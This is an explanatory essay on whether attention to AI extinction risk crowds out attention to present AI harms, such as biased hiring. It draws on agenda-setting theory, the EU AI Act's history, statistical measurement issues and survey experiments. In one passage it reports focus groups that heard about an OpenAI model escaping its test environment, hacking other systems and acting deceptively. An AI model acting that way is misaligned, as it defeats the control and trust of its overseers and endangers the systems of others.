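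If policy moves only after twelve units have built up, the same calculation gives 10.1. Policy moves by twelve units a year in both cases, but the extra friction makes the changes rarer and larger. An observer who saw only the final month might credit whatever open letter had just appeared and overlook the previous eleven months of pressure.

This example assumes that pressure never fades, but public interest does. Suppose instead that half of the accumulated pressure drains away each month before the new unit arrives. A concern that gains one unit a month then never reaches two units, and policy never changes. A concern that gains twelve units in a single month passes either threshold at once and gets a law, although both concerns receive the same attention over a year. This is a serious problem for people who campaign against slow, steady harms such as biased hiring, unless they can attach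 their proposals to a burst of attention to someone else's concern.

Government records show the predicted pattern. Baumgartner and colleagues examined yearly changes in 60 categories of the US federal budget from 1947 to 2003, and found more tiny and huge changes, and fewer moderate ones, than a bell curve would have. Beyer and colleagues describe a 2003 study of 15 American data series, ranging from elections and stock returns to hearings, laws and budgets, which found sharper jumps where collective action was harder. A later comparison of the United States, Belgium and Denmark also found that, in each country, jumps were sharper where there was more friction.

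*Measuring the stasis* (2024) uses kurtosis to examine whether partisan polarization has increased the friction in American policymaking. Between 1948 and 2020, kurtosis rose for budget changes, as would be expected if polarization had increased friction, but fell for public laws. The researchers interpret these results together as a tendency toward fewer laws with higher stakes and longer waits between them. That is plausible for a Congress that packs many measures into one bill, but under the simple friction model, kurtosis should have risen for laws too. Much besides polarization changed over those seven decades.

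Friction inside institutions can't fully explain sudden shifts in priorities either. In *Stability and change in the public's policy agenda*, Yildirim (2022) analyzed nearly a million Americans' answers to the "most important problem" question from 1939 to 2015. The public's priorities jumped more often and more severely than institutions' agendas did, although the public has no committees or vetoes. Yildirim attributes this to limited human attention. If the same holds for AI, bursts of public alarm will be more common than chances to pass a law, and many will end with nothing adopted.

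### Ethical language without specific proposals

Evidence on American AI policy before ChatGPT suggests how much a ready proposal matters. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analyzed 63 AI documents that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020 and later singled out as strategically important. They included strategies, technical reports, ethical principles and requests for information. Schiff labeled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, proposals and events they discussed.

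Ethical language appeared in 57 of the 63 documents and innovation in 59, but innovation was the leading theme in 40 and ethics in only 12. Ethics tended to appear in introductions and mission statements, and less often in specific measures. Fairness and bias came up in 41 documents, but together with inequality, civil rights, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values, they made up only about 16% of all mentions of problems. More than half of the proposals were for cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, or training workers.

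Schiff offers explanations that match Kingdon's tests for a proposal. Officials thought engineers could do something about privacy, but in 2019 the federal standards agency was unsure how to write ethical considerations into technical standards. Values mattered too. Many documents recommended retraining workers, but almost none recommended a stronger safety net or redistributive taxes. Agencies also kept to familiar work. The highway safety agency could handle the crash risks of self-driving cars but had no obvious way to address inequality.

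Nearly 96% of officials' mentions of events concerned developments such as technical advances and military rivalry. Officials rarely mentioned scandals over biased facial recognition and wrongful arrests, or the warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. So in these documents, worries about present harms and worries about catastrophe both had much less influence than the hope of economic gain, and worries about catastrophe had not displaced those about present harms.

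Schiff did all the labeling alone and calls the explanations preliminary. The documents come mostly from the executive branch, so they show little about Congress. They also cover a period without a large burst of public alarm about AI, so the study supports the part of the theory about ready proposals more than the part about timing.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is a better test of timing because ChatGPT appeared while European lawmakers were still writing it. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021 as a law about specific uses of AI. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and imposed duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, credit and policing. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme, because one company trains them and many others adapt them for uses as different as writing poems and screening job applicants. The proposal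 had no separate rules for them.

Some European lawmakers had noticed the lack of rules for general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The governments of EU member states had been discussing the technology since 2021, and the joint position they adopted six days after the release already included provisions on it. The Future of Life Institute had also lobbied for such rules since 2021. Specialists had been doing what Kingdon calls "softening up", promoting a proposal before most people had heard of the problem. ChatGPT gave that proposal a large audience, and in June 2023 the European Parliament backed much more detailed duties for the companies that build these models.

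The policy window almost closed in autumn 2023. France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on foundation models and preferred codes of conduct, partly because they hoped to have leading AI companies of their own. Negotiators reached a deal that December after three days of talks. European elections were due the following June, so if the talks had failed, the whole AI Act could have been left to a new parliament.

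The final act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. One burst of attention thus produced rules in the same chapter for both authors worried about copyright and people worried about losing control of AI.

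The earlier provisions mostly survived. The list of banned practices grew from four to eight, including new bans on practices such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. All eight areas of high-risk use in the 2021 draft remained, and lawmakers added a duty for public bodies and some companies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. They also weakened the high-risk rules by exempting systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but the governments had proposed a similar exemption before ChatGPT became famous, so the new chapter probably didn't cause it. It is harder to tell whether the chapter affected the rules on police use of facial recognition, because negotiators settled those in the same December talks as the rules on models and may have privately traded one for the other.

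Events after adoption were less reassuring for people concerned with bias. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them because the technical standards companies needed were late and businesses complained about the cost. The 2026 amendments moved the rules for uses such as hiring to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, but left the main duties for general-purpose models in place. These high-risk rules, which were in the original draft, will therefore take effect more than two years after the general-purpose duties that lawmakers added late.

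The change in political mood explains the delay to the high-risk rules at least as well as displacement does. By 2025 many European leaders worried more about falling behind the United States and China than about the dangers of AI, and the approaching deadline forced them to decide what to do. Policy windows can also open for people who want weaker rules. A supporter of the displacement view could argue that work on general-purpose models used up officials' time and so delayed the standards for everything else. That may have contributed, but industry's objections and the slow work on standards could have delayed the high-risk rules even if the act had ignored general-purpose models.

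The same amendments added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Such images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had caused an outcry early in 2026. The harm was obvious, the remedy was simple, and a suitable bill was already moving through Parliament. The law thus prohibited one present harm while postponing protection against another, biased hiring, which is hard to explain if present harms gain and lose attention together.

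### Recognizing a window in advance

The history of the AI Act fits Kingdon's theory at every step, but the theory would also have fit if the talks had failed, because an analyst could have said that the politics stream wasn't ready, given France and Germany's objections. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg state the framework's central hypothesis as a prediction that the agenda is more likely to change when a window opens, the streams are ready, and an entrepreneur promotes the change. They mention 645 articles from 2000 to 2022 that applied the framework. They acknowledge the old criticism that researchers who use it often tell stories instead of testing hypotheses, but think scholars now have the tools to do better.

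To test the timing view on AI, a researcher would have to define beforehand what counts as a window and a ready proposal. The researcher could list the AI bills in a legislature every January, record which ones had finished text, a committed sponsor and a committee willing to hear them, and check which had passed after the next burst of attention. Readiness would matter less than the theory implies if half-finished bills did as well as finished ones with similar support, and so would the burst if finished bills passed just as often in quiet months.

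Baumgartner and colleagues concede that their theory can't predict when a punctuation will come or how it will end. It does predict the overall pattern of many small changes and a few large ones. A forecaster could therefore reasonably expect a major American AI law, if one passes, to pass suddenly after a long period of inaction, but couldn't use the theory to predict the year or which danger the law would address.

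Some windows open on predictable dates, however. Elections, the annual defense bill and deadlines in existing laws all force politicians to make decisions. The AI Act's August 2026 deadline, for example, was known two years ahead. Campaigners can prepare for such dates, but it helps to have lawyers and lobbyists who track them full time. Signé describes an argument by Khanal and colleagues that the largest technology companies can influence problems, proposals and politics at once, so they don't have to wait for a window to open. If so, money explains some of the success that appears to come from good timing.

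A well-timed proposal will also fail if the people in power reject it on principle. The federal officials in Schiff's study had five years to recommend redistributive taxes as a response to automation, and hardly any did. Sudden alarm about jobs might have made them discuss the idea more, but they would probably still have preferred to retrain workers.

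## How to tell displacement from growth in the data

Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 stories about AI in one month and 300 in the next, after a dramatic warning about extinction. Stories on catastrophic AI risk rise from 10 to 90, and stories on present harms, which make up the rest, rise from 90 to 210. Present harms have still fallen from 90% of AI coverage to 70%, so a campaigner against bias who sees only the percentages will probably conclude that coverage of extinction is crowding out coverage of bias.

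The most common mistake in arguments about whether AI risks compete for attention is to treat a falling share of coverage as a loss of coverage. The opposite mistake is to treat the 120 extra stories as proof that the warning helped, when they might have appeared anyway.

### Shares and counts

A concern can lose share and still gain stories if total coverage grows fast enough. Let *A* be the number of AI stories and *s* the share of them on catastrophic risk, with 0 marking the month before the surge and 1 the month after. The number of stories on present harms is *A* × (1 − *s*), so it rises whenever

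*A*₁ / *A*₀ > (1 − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₁)

In the example, the left side is 3 and the right side is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or 1.29. AI coverage had to grow by 29% to keep the number of stories on present harms from falling, and it grew by 200%. If it had grown by only 20%, to 120 stories, with the same change in shares, stories on present harms would have dropped from 90 to 84.

The condition is harder to meet when catastrophic risk takes a larger share. From the same starting point, AI coverage has to grow by a factor of 1.8 if catastrophic risk reaches half of all AI stories, and by a factor of 9 if it reaches 90%. Displacement is therefore most plausible in the few days when one warning fills nearly all the AI news.

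AI coverage also includes stories about products and stock prices, so in practice the comparison should directly use the share of AI coverage about present harms. If that share falls from 30% to 20%, the amount of coverage of present harms stays the same when total AI coverage grows by half.

Most research on what political parties talk about uses percentages, because they make large and small parties comparable. Ennser-Jedenastik, Haselmayer and colleagues (2022), in *Issue substitution or volume expansion?*, point out that a party can raise an issue's percentage either by talking less about other issues, which they call issue substitution, or by putting out more messages in total, which they call volume expansion.

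A study of almost 20,000 press releases from members of the Austrian parliament between 2013 and 2017, a period that included the 2015 refugee crisis, found that parties that already issued many press releases were more likely to substitute one topic for another, while those that issued fewer tended to expand their total output. The researchers attribute this to diminishing returns, since journalists will take only so many messages from one party. By analogy, a newspaper that runs five AI stories a month can easily add a few on extinction, but a specialist site that already publishes all day may have to drop something.

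Counts can also mislead. If the 100 and 300 stories came from a news archive that had grown from 10,000 to 30,000 stories by adding outlets, present harms would have fallen from 0.9% of all news to 0.7%. AI coverage would have grown only because the archive did.

Whether shares or counts are the better measure depends on whether the total is fixed. In *A comparison of methods for analysing compositional data*, Tomova, Walmsley and colleagues (2025) compare two kinds of health data. A day always has 1,440 minutes, so anyone who exercises for longer has to spend less time on something else. Calories have no fixed total, so a person can eat more carbohydrates without eating less protein. For minutes, models that use proportions are mathematically equivalent to models that use amounts, but for calories the two can give radically different estimates. A legislature's floor time is also fixed, so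 shares measure it well. The number of stories on a newspaper's website is less constrained, so coverage of one topic can grow without reducing coverage of another.

### Why shares seem to compete

Shares of coverage appear to trade off even when coverage of one risk has no effect on coverage of another. With only two risks, one share is always 100% minus the other, so the correlation between them is exactly −1. This would be true even if an editor chose the number of stories on each risk by rolling separate dice.

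With more categories, at least one negative correlation is still unavoidable. The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall when the other rises. Any share has zero covariance with the total of all shares, because that total is always 100%. This means the share's covariances with all the shares, including itself, add up to zero. Its covariance with itself is its variance, which is positive if the share changes at all, so its covariances with the other shares must add up to a negative number. *Complex thinking and social entrepreneurship* notes that every row of a correlation table for such data therefore contains a negative entry.

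In *Compositional data analysis*, Greenacre (2021) uses the example of European governments dividing their spending among defense, the economy, health and education. He writes that correlations between these percentages would make no sense, partly because the correlation between health and education would change if someone added culture or social protection to the table. Similarly, adding product launches to a count of AI stories can change the apparent relationship between the shares of coverage given to extinction and bias, even though the newspapers printed the same stories.

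However, the correlation between two particular shares doesn't have to be negative. Schwager, Mallick and colleagues show in *A Bayesian method for detecting pairwise associations in compositional data* (2017) that it can take any value from −1 to +1 even when the underlying counts are uncorrelated. A spurious positive correlation appears when two categories are large and steady and the rest vary a lot. For example, a newspaper might run 20 stories on bias and 20 on extinction every month, while its stories on AI products jump from 60 to 160. The shares for bias and extinction then each fall from 20% of AI coverage to 10%, and they recover together when product coverage drops back. An analyst who saw only the shares might mistake this for spillover.

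Statisticians often deal with this problem by using ratios. Greenacre explains that the ratio of two parts stays the same whatever other categories a researcher adds or removes. In the original example, the ratio of present-harm stories to catastrophic-risk stories fell from 9 to about 2.3. This ratio is a sound measure of the balance between the two, but it can't distinguish displacement from growth, because it would also have fallen to about 2.3 if the newspaper had kept to 100 AI stories and cut present-harm stories to 70.

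### Entropy as a measure of diversity

Some researchers measure how evenly attention is spread across a whole agenda instead of tracking one issue's share. In *The Importance of Attention Diversity and How to Measure It*, Boydstun, Bevan and Thomas (2014) compared four measures of this diversity. They recommended entropy (from which the effective number of issues is calculated) and a rescaled version of it, mainly because entropy responds better than the alternatives to small changes when one issue dominates or attention is almost even.

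Calculated with natural logarithms (ln), the newspaper's entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.61:

before: −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.33

after: −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.61

The maximum for two issues is ln 2, or 0.69, so the diversity of AI coverage rose from 47% of the maximum to 88%. The effective number of issues rose from about 1.4 to 1.8.

The extinction warning thus made AI coverage more diverse, because it brought attention to the concern that had been getting less. But entropy depends only on shares, so it would also be 0.61 if the paper had published 70 stories on present harms and 30 on catastrophic risk. It also doesn't depend on which issue has which share. If catastrophic risk had gone from 10% of the coverage to 90%, entropy would have been 0.33 both before and after, even though the two issues had swapped shares.

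In *Big & rich*, Lewallen (2026) objects more generally that many different agendas have statistically indistinguishable entropy values. He proposes measuring richness (how many issues an agenda covers) separately from evenness (how equally it divides attention among them).

Entropy is more useful for asking whether a broader debate attracts more attention. Boydstun and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Boydstun, which found that when front-page *New York Times* coverage of a policy area became more evenly spread across its subtopics, the area tended to take up more of the front page in the next period. If AI follows this pattern, extinction warnings that broaden the debate could increase coverage of AI as a whole. Coverage of present harms might then grow, although stories unrelated to AI would have to leave the front page.

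### What would have happened without the surge

Even a correct count shows only that coverage of present harms rose from 90 stories to 210. The effect of the surge is 210 minus the number of stories the newspaper would have published on present harms without it. If that number is 150, the surge added 60 stories, which is spillover. If it is 250, the surge reduced coverage of present harms by 40 stories, which is displacement, even though that coverage more than doubled.

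Researchers have to estimate that number because they can't observe it, and this is difficult when the same event draws attention to both concerns. When a company releases a powerful new model, reporters may write about the jobs it could replace and also about whether anyone can control it. Attention to both concerns then rises in the same week, though neither increase caused the other.

A common cause can also make attention to several concerns fall at the same time. *Effects of the Core Functions of Government* (Jennings, Bevan and colleagues, 2011) analyzed the annual policy speeches of governments in six countries. When governments gave more attention to subjects such as defense and the economy, their agendas became less diverse. The researchers argue that optional subjects get in only when these core concerns are less pressing. A war could therefore push both deepfakes and extinction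 out of a president's speech, and both might return when it ended. Attention to the two would then be positively correlated without any spillover between them.

A coincidence can also look like displacement. If a long trial over biased hiring ends the same week a safety researcher resigns, stories about bias will drop as stories about extinction rise, but the stories about bias would have dropped even without the resignation.

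The way researchers classify stories can make the data show either displacement or growth. Many articles about an extinction warning mention deepfakes or job loss in a later paragraph. If researchers count such an article under every danger it mentions, the concerns will tend to rise together. If they allow each article only one main topic, an article classified under extinction doesn't count as coverage of present harms, even if half of it is about them.

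A researcher can allow for a common cause, such as the release of a new model, by tracking something that the release affects but the warning doesn't. A release should increase coverage of AI products as well as AI dangers. If stories on present harms grew much more than stories on products, the release is less likely to be the whole explanation. A researcher could also compare countries where the same model came out but newspapers covered the warning to different extents.

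### Four research designs

The three views predict different results, and the difference is clearer in some research designs than in others.

| Design | Displacement view | Spillover view | Timing view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time series of several concerns | After catastrophic risk gains, present harms get fewer stories than expected | Present harms get more stories than expected | Both gain during a burst, then separate when lawmakers choose what to act on |
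| Unexpected event about one danger | Present harms lose stories soon afterwards | Present harms gain stories | Both gain at first, and concerns with a ready proposal last longer on the policy agenda |
| Survey experiment | People who read about extinction worry less about present harms | They worry more about present harms | No consistent effect on worry |
| Forced choice under a real limit | Catastrophic risk gains mainly at the expense of present harms | Both gain at the expense of subjects unrelated to AI | The concern with a workable proposal in front of the right institution wins |

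Time-series analysis tracks several concerns over months or years to test whether a rise in one precedes a fall or a rise in another. Zhu used it to study the deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, and Grunewald used it in regressions on attention to AI risks. Including several issues matters because, in a preliminary test, Zhu found that models with only one issue exaggerated the effect of that issue's news coverage by 30% to 78%.

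In *Dynamic Pie*, Philips, Rutherford and Whitten (2016) similarly criticize studies that compare one category with everything else, and propose a way to model trade-offs among several categories over time. Such a model could help show whether extinction risk gained its share of attention from AI bias or from unrelated topics such as football. But it describes only shares, so researchers still need counts to find out whether total attention grew.

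Time series remain vulnerable to common causes. In *Look Over There. Where?*, Jokinsky, Lipsmeyer and colleagues found that different groups of Americans changed their answers to the "most important problem" question in very similar ways in response to economic and international shocks. If a big AI story also affects everyone at once, researchers will struggle to find an unaffected group for comparison.

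Studies of unexpected events compare attention just before and just after them. In Austria, the share of people who named immigration as one of the country's two most important issues rose from about 20% to 56% during 2015. The parties' press releases could not have produced such a change, so the direction of cause and effect is fairly clear. For AI, the best event to study would be unexpected and concern only one danger. A resignation over extinction risk comes closer to this than the release of a new model, which raises many concerns at once. An open letter is less suitable if its organizers timed it because AI was already in the news.

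Even with a good event, the length of the comparison affects the result. Displacement may show up in the first few days, while reporters are busy with the warning, and spillover may appear only months later, when a newspaper has hired someone to cover AI. A study that stops after two weeks could miss the spillover, but one that runs for a year will include many other events that affect coverage.

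Survey experiments deal best with common causes. Researchers randomly assign people to read about extinction, present harms or something else, then ask how worried they are about each danger. A new model may have alarmed some of them the day before, but random assignment spreads those people across the groups. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) applied this design to AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

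These experiments measure concern rather than attention, so they are poorly suited to finding a limit on attention. They also leave out editors and committee chairs, who may do the displacing. If a study large enough to detect a modest effect finds none, that is strong evidence against displacement in readers' minds, but displacement could still happen in a newsroom.

Forced choices, such as how to divide a fixed budget, match the claim that attention is zero-sum most closely. Zhu thought that budgets were the best measure of the policy agenda, because scarce resources force policymakers to set priorities. He also noted critics' complaint that surveys may create an artificial limit by letting people name only one or two problems. A survey that asks people to divide $100 between extinction and bias has the same weakness. Every extra dollar for one must come from the other, so the result is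 zero-sum however people answer.

A funding choice is more informative if it includes subjects unrelated to AI. Consider a foundation that spends $1 million on catastrophic AI risk, $3 million on present AI harms and $6 million on other causes. The next year it has the same budget but spends $3 million on catastrophic risk, so everything else must lose $2 million. If the other programs shared the cut in proportion to their size, present harms would lose about $670,000. A much larger loss would suggest that the two AI programs compete more with each other than with the foundation's other causes. If present harms also gained money, that would give some support to the spillover view, unless the foundation had already planned the increase.

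The timing view is harder to test with a single forced choice, because in hindsight almost any winner can seem to have been ready. Researchers would need to observe many choices and record beforehand which concerns had a finished proposal. If those concerns won no more often than others with similar support, readiness would not explain which concerns win.

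## Whether worry about one AI risk lowers worry about another

If worry about AI is zero-sum, people who read that AI could wipe out humanity should worry less about biased software and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 people overall. Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms.

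### Three experiments with news headlines

The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once. The researchers preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

The experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be similar across the three topics.

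Participants then rated statements about catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment the main measure was "capability", which asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. A single answer could not clearly show, for example, that someone thought deepfakes were certain but bearable, or that extinction was improbable but would be a huge harm. In the second experiment they therefore split the question into "likelihood", the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact", how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

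The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings compared with reading nothing. A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if all were false, three or four would probably pass that test by luck, so the table gives P values they adjusted for the number of tests.

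| Rating | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk, capability | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Catastrophic risk, capability | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Catastrophic risk, capability | 1–10 | Third | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Present harms, capability | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Present harms, capability | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Present harms, capability | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
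| Present harms, likelihood | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Present harms, likelihood | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms, impact | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Present harms, impact | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points. After adjustment, the fall just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and in the larger third experiment perceived impact rose slightly. If the fall was real, it may have been a contrast effect. Losing a job to software can seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity, even if they fear it as much as before.

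In the third experiment, people rated AI as less capable of causing a catastrophe than of causing present harms, and rated a catastrophe as less likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Present harms remained the bigger concern even among people who had just read the extinction headlines. Ratings of catastrophic risks and present harms formed separate clusters, so participants seem to have seen them as separate issues. The spillover view is most plausible when people see AI's dangers as a single issue, so the separate clusters are weak evidence against it.

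### How much the experiments rule out

Finding no consistent fall is informative only if the experiments could have detected one, and the published figures allow a rough check. In the third experiment, the extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.31 points out of 10. If worry about AI were strictly zero-sum, the same rating for present harms should have fallen by about as much, but it rose by 0.14. The unadjusted P value of 0.27 implies a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from about −0.11 to +0.39. A fall of 0.31 is well outside that range, so a one-for-one exchange is very unlikely on this measure, although the 0.31 is itself uncertain and a small fall is still possible. For impact, the same calculation gives a range from −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall as large as the one in the second experiment.

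*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, overstates the results when it concludes that extinction headlines clearly raised concern about present harms, at least as much as headlines about those harms did. The first experiment supports a rise, but it used the capability question that the researchers later found unsatisfactory. In the third experiment, the rise was smaller and no longer significant after adjustment. The control group read nothing, so any rise could be a reaction to reading any bad news about AI.

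The treatment was also mild, since five headlines take only a minute or two to read, and by 2024 most participants had probably been hearing about AI and extinction for a year. If the warnings of 2023 had already distracted some of them from other AI risks, they would have been spread across all four groups, so comparing the groups would not have revealed the effect.

Longer exposure can change minds, at least among people who choose it. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people about whether advanced AI would kill everyone, before and after an hour-long event at Harvard. The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and estimates changed most among people who had heard little about the subject before. Soares was also the speaker, and the audience had come to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone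 Dies*. The survey had no questions about jobs, bias or children, so it can't show whether those worries shrank as fear of extinction grew.

The most serious limit is that people can raise one rating without lowering another. Suppose a woman rates her concern about biased hiring at 7 out of 10 and her concern about extinction at 5. After she reads several alarming articles, her rating for extinction rises to 8 while her rating for bias stays at 7. An experiment that compares ratings would find no distraction, but if she has time to write only one letter to her senator, it will now be about extinction instead of bias. The shifts in the actual experiments were much smaller. The extinction headlines narrowed the gap between the capability ratings for catastrophic risk and present harms but did not close it. On the five-point scale, they raised the catastrophic risk rating by 0.10 points more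 than the present harms rating in the first experiment, and by 0.13 points more in the third.

Some of Hoes and Gilardi's other questions came closer to making participants choose between risks. They asked participants to rank outcomes by impact, and later also by likelihood, and asked about support for AI policies and a petition for responsible AI development. They list these measures in the article but report results only for capability, likelihood and impact. Of the missing results, the rankings would be the most useful, because they made people put one danger ahead of another. The petition would be less useful, since someone could sign it out of fear of either deepfakes or extinction.

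### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists were already debating whether worries compete, mostly in connection with climate change. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so becoming more afraid of one threat makes them less afraid of others. The idea goes back to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who argued in 1991 that people have limited resources for coping with losses. Elke Weber developed it for environmental risks, notably in a 2006 article on why global warming did not frighten people. *Credible Threat* (2020) uses the term "worry budget" for the same idea.

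*Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* (2023) describes the rival hypothesis, affect generalization, in which worry about one threat increases concern about related threats. The two hypotheses apply the displacement and spillover views to a single person's feelings.

Weber and Lorraine Whitmarsh gave the finite pool of worry hypothesis some early support when both found that the 2008 recession displaced concern about climate change. The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test because it frightened almost everyone at once and was unrelated to the climate.

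For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell very slightly, by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

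Public discussion changed much more. Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Every month in the later period had a lower share than any month in the earlier one. The total number of tweets would have had to more than double for the number containing "climate" to stay the same.

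Tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5% of the total. If they had displaced tweets on every other subject in equal proportion, the climate share would have fallen from 0.145% to about 0.143%, but it fell much further. Part of the reason is that the count left out tweets that said "coronavirus" or "lockdown", and that lockdowns stopped most climate marches. But climate activists and people worried about the virus may also have been competing for the attention of the same audience, people who tweet about global threats. People who tweet about AI's dangers could form a similar audience, in which case attention to extinction could reduce attention to bias even if football and celebrity gossip lost almost none.

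Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, examined worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that attention may be a finite pool, but found little evidence that worry is.

*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the study, found that attention to climate change and terrorism on Twitter and in the news fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but attention to the economy and unemployment rose with it. The pandemic was closing businesses, so a story about the virus was often also a story about jobs, much as Gulf War stories in Zhu's data had been partly about the recession. Attention to different AI risks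 may also rise together when one event involves several of them. For example, an AI agent that broke out of a company's systems and stole customers' data would raise concerns about both loss of control and privacy, while a philosopher's warning about superintelligence would mostly be about loss of control.

They also found that people who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about climate change, and summed this up as "worry begets worry". This fits affect generalization, but it doesn't prove that worry about the virus caused the extra worry about the climate, because a bad month can also make someone more anxious about everything.

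Some research does support the idea of a finite pool of worry. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry since the recession, so that even a pandemic could not displace it. If so, worries about AI may still be easier to displace than a fear people have had for 20 years, because most people started thinking about AI's dangers only after ChatGPT appeared.

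### Whether present harms reduce fear of catastrophe

There is less evidence on the opposite complaint, that present harms draw concern away from extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's study included participants who read only about present harms, which could test this, but the article gives no figures for how those headlines changed ratings of catastrophic risk. A reader who commented on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* noted this gap and said there is no strong reason to expect the same result in both directions.

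Attention to present harms could well affect worry about extinction differently than the reverse. Extinction is so extreme that hearing about bias seems unlikely to make anyone think it less terrible. But hearing about present harms could make extinction seem less likely. Someone who reads that a chatbot invents court cases may decide that such an unreliable machine won't take over the world.

The closest evidence comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran with conservative and liberal men and women in the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes scripts that began with present harms, such as job loss and harm to children, before moving on to catastrophe. Participants used a dial to record their reactions during the script. The firm theorized that it could win people's trust by talking about dangers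 they already knew, then use that trust to introduce the larger ones.

In July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They stopped treating catastrophic risk as far-fetched.

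So starting with present harms did not prevent these people from taking catastrophe seriously, which counts a little against displacement. Present harms didn't produce that concern on their own either, since the July script had also started with them. No group heard a script without present harms, and the incident was not the only change between the two rounds. Engagious also replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing, and added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear about catastrophe with or without hearing about present harms first.

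### When people have to choose

Extinction ranks much lower in surveys that force a choice than in those that ask for ratings. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving everything a high score.

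Jobs ranked first, children also did very well, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was last or second to last in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers think this is because people avoid reminders of death and have trouble relating to a danger that nobody has experienced. The result counts against the argument that extinction crowds out other dangers because it is dramatic. A dramatic risk may get front-page coverage without making readers want to sign a petition about it.

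Despite the low score, about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI in other polls that Trippenbach and colleagues report. In their own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Loss of control therefore worried about as many people as the other risks when they could express as many worries as they liked, but a closely related danger ranked last when they had to choose. The comparison is loose because the samples and questions were different.

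Each theme had three messages, so the results also depend a good deal on wording. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the results for the whole mental health theme. Most of the researchers work for organizations that want the public to demand stronger rules on AI, and they were looking for messages that would help create that demand.

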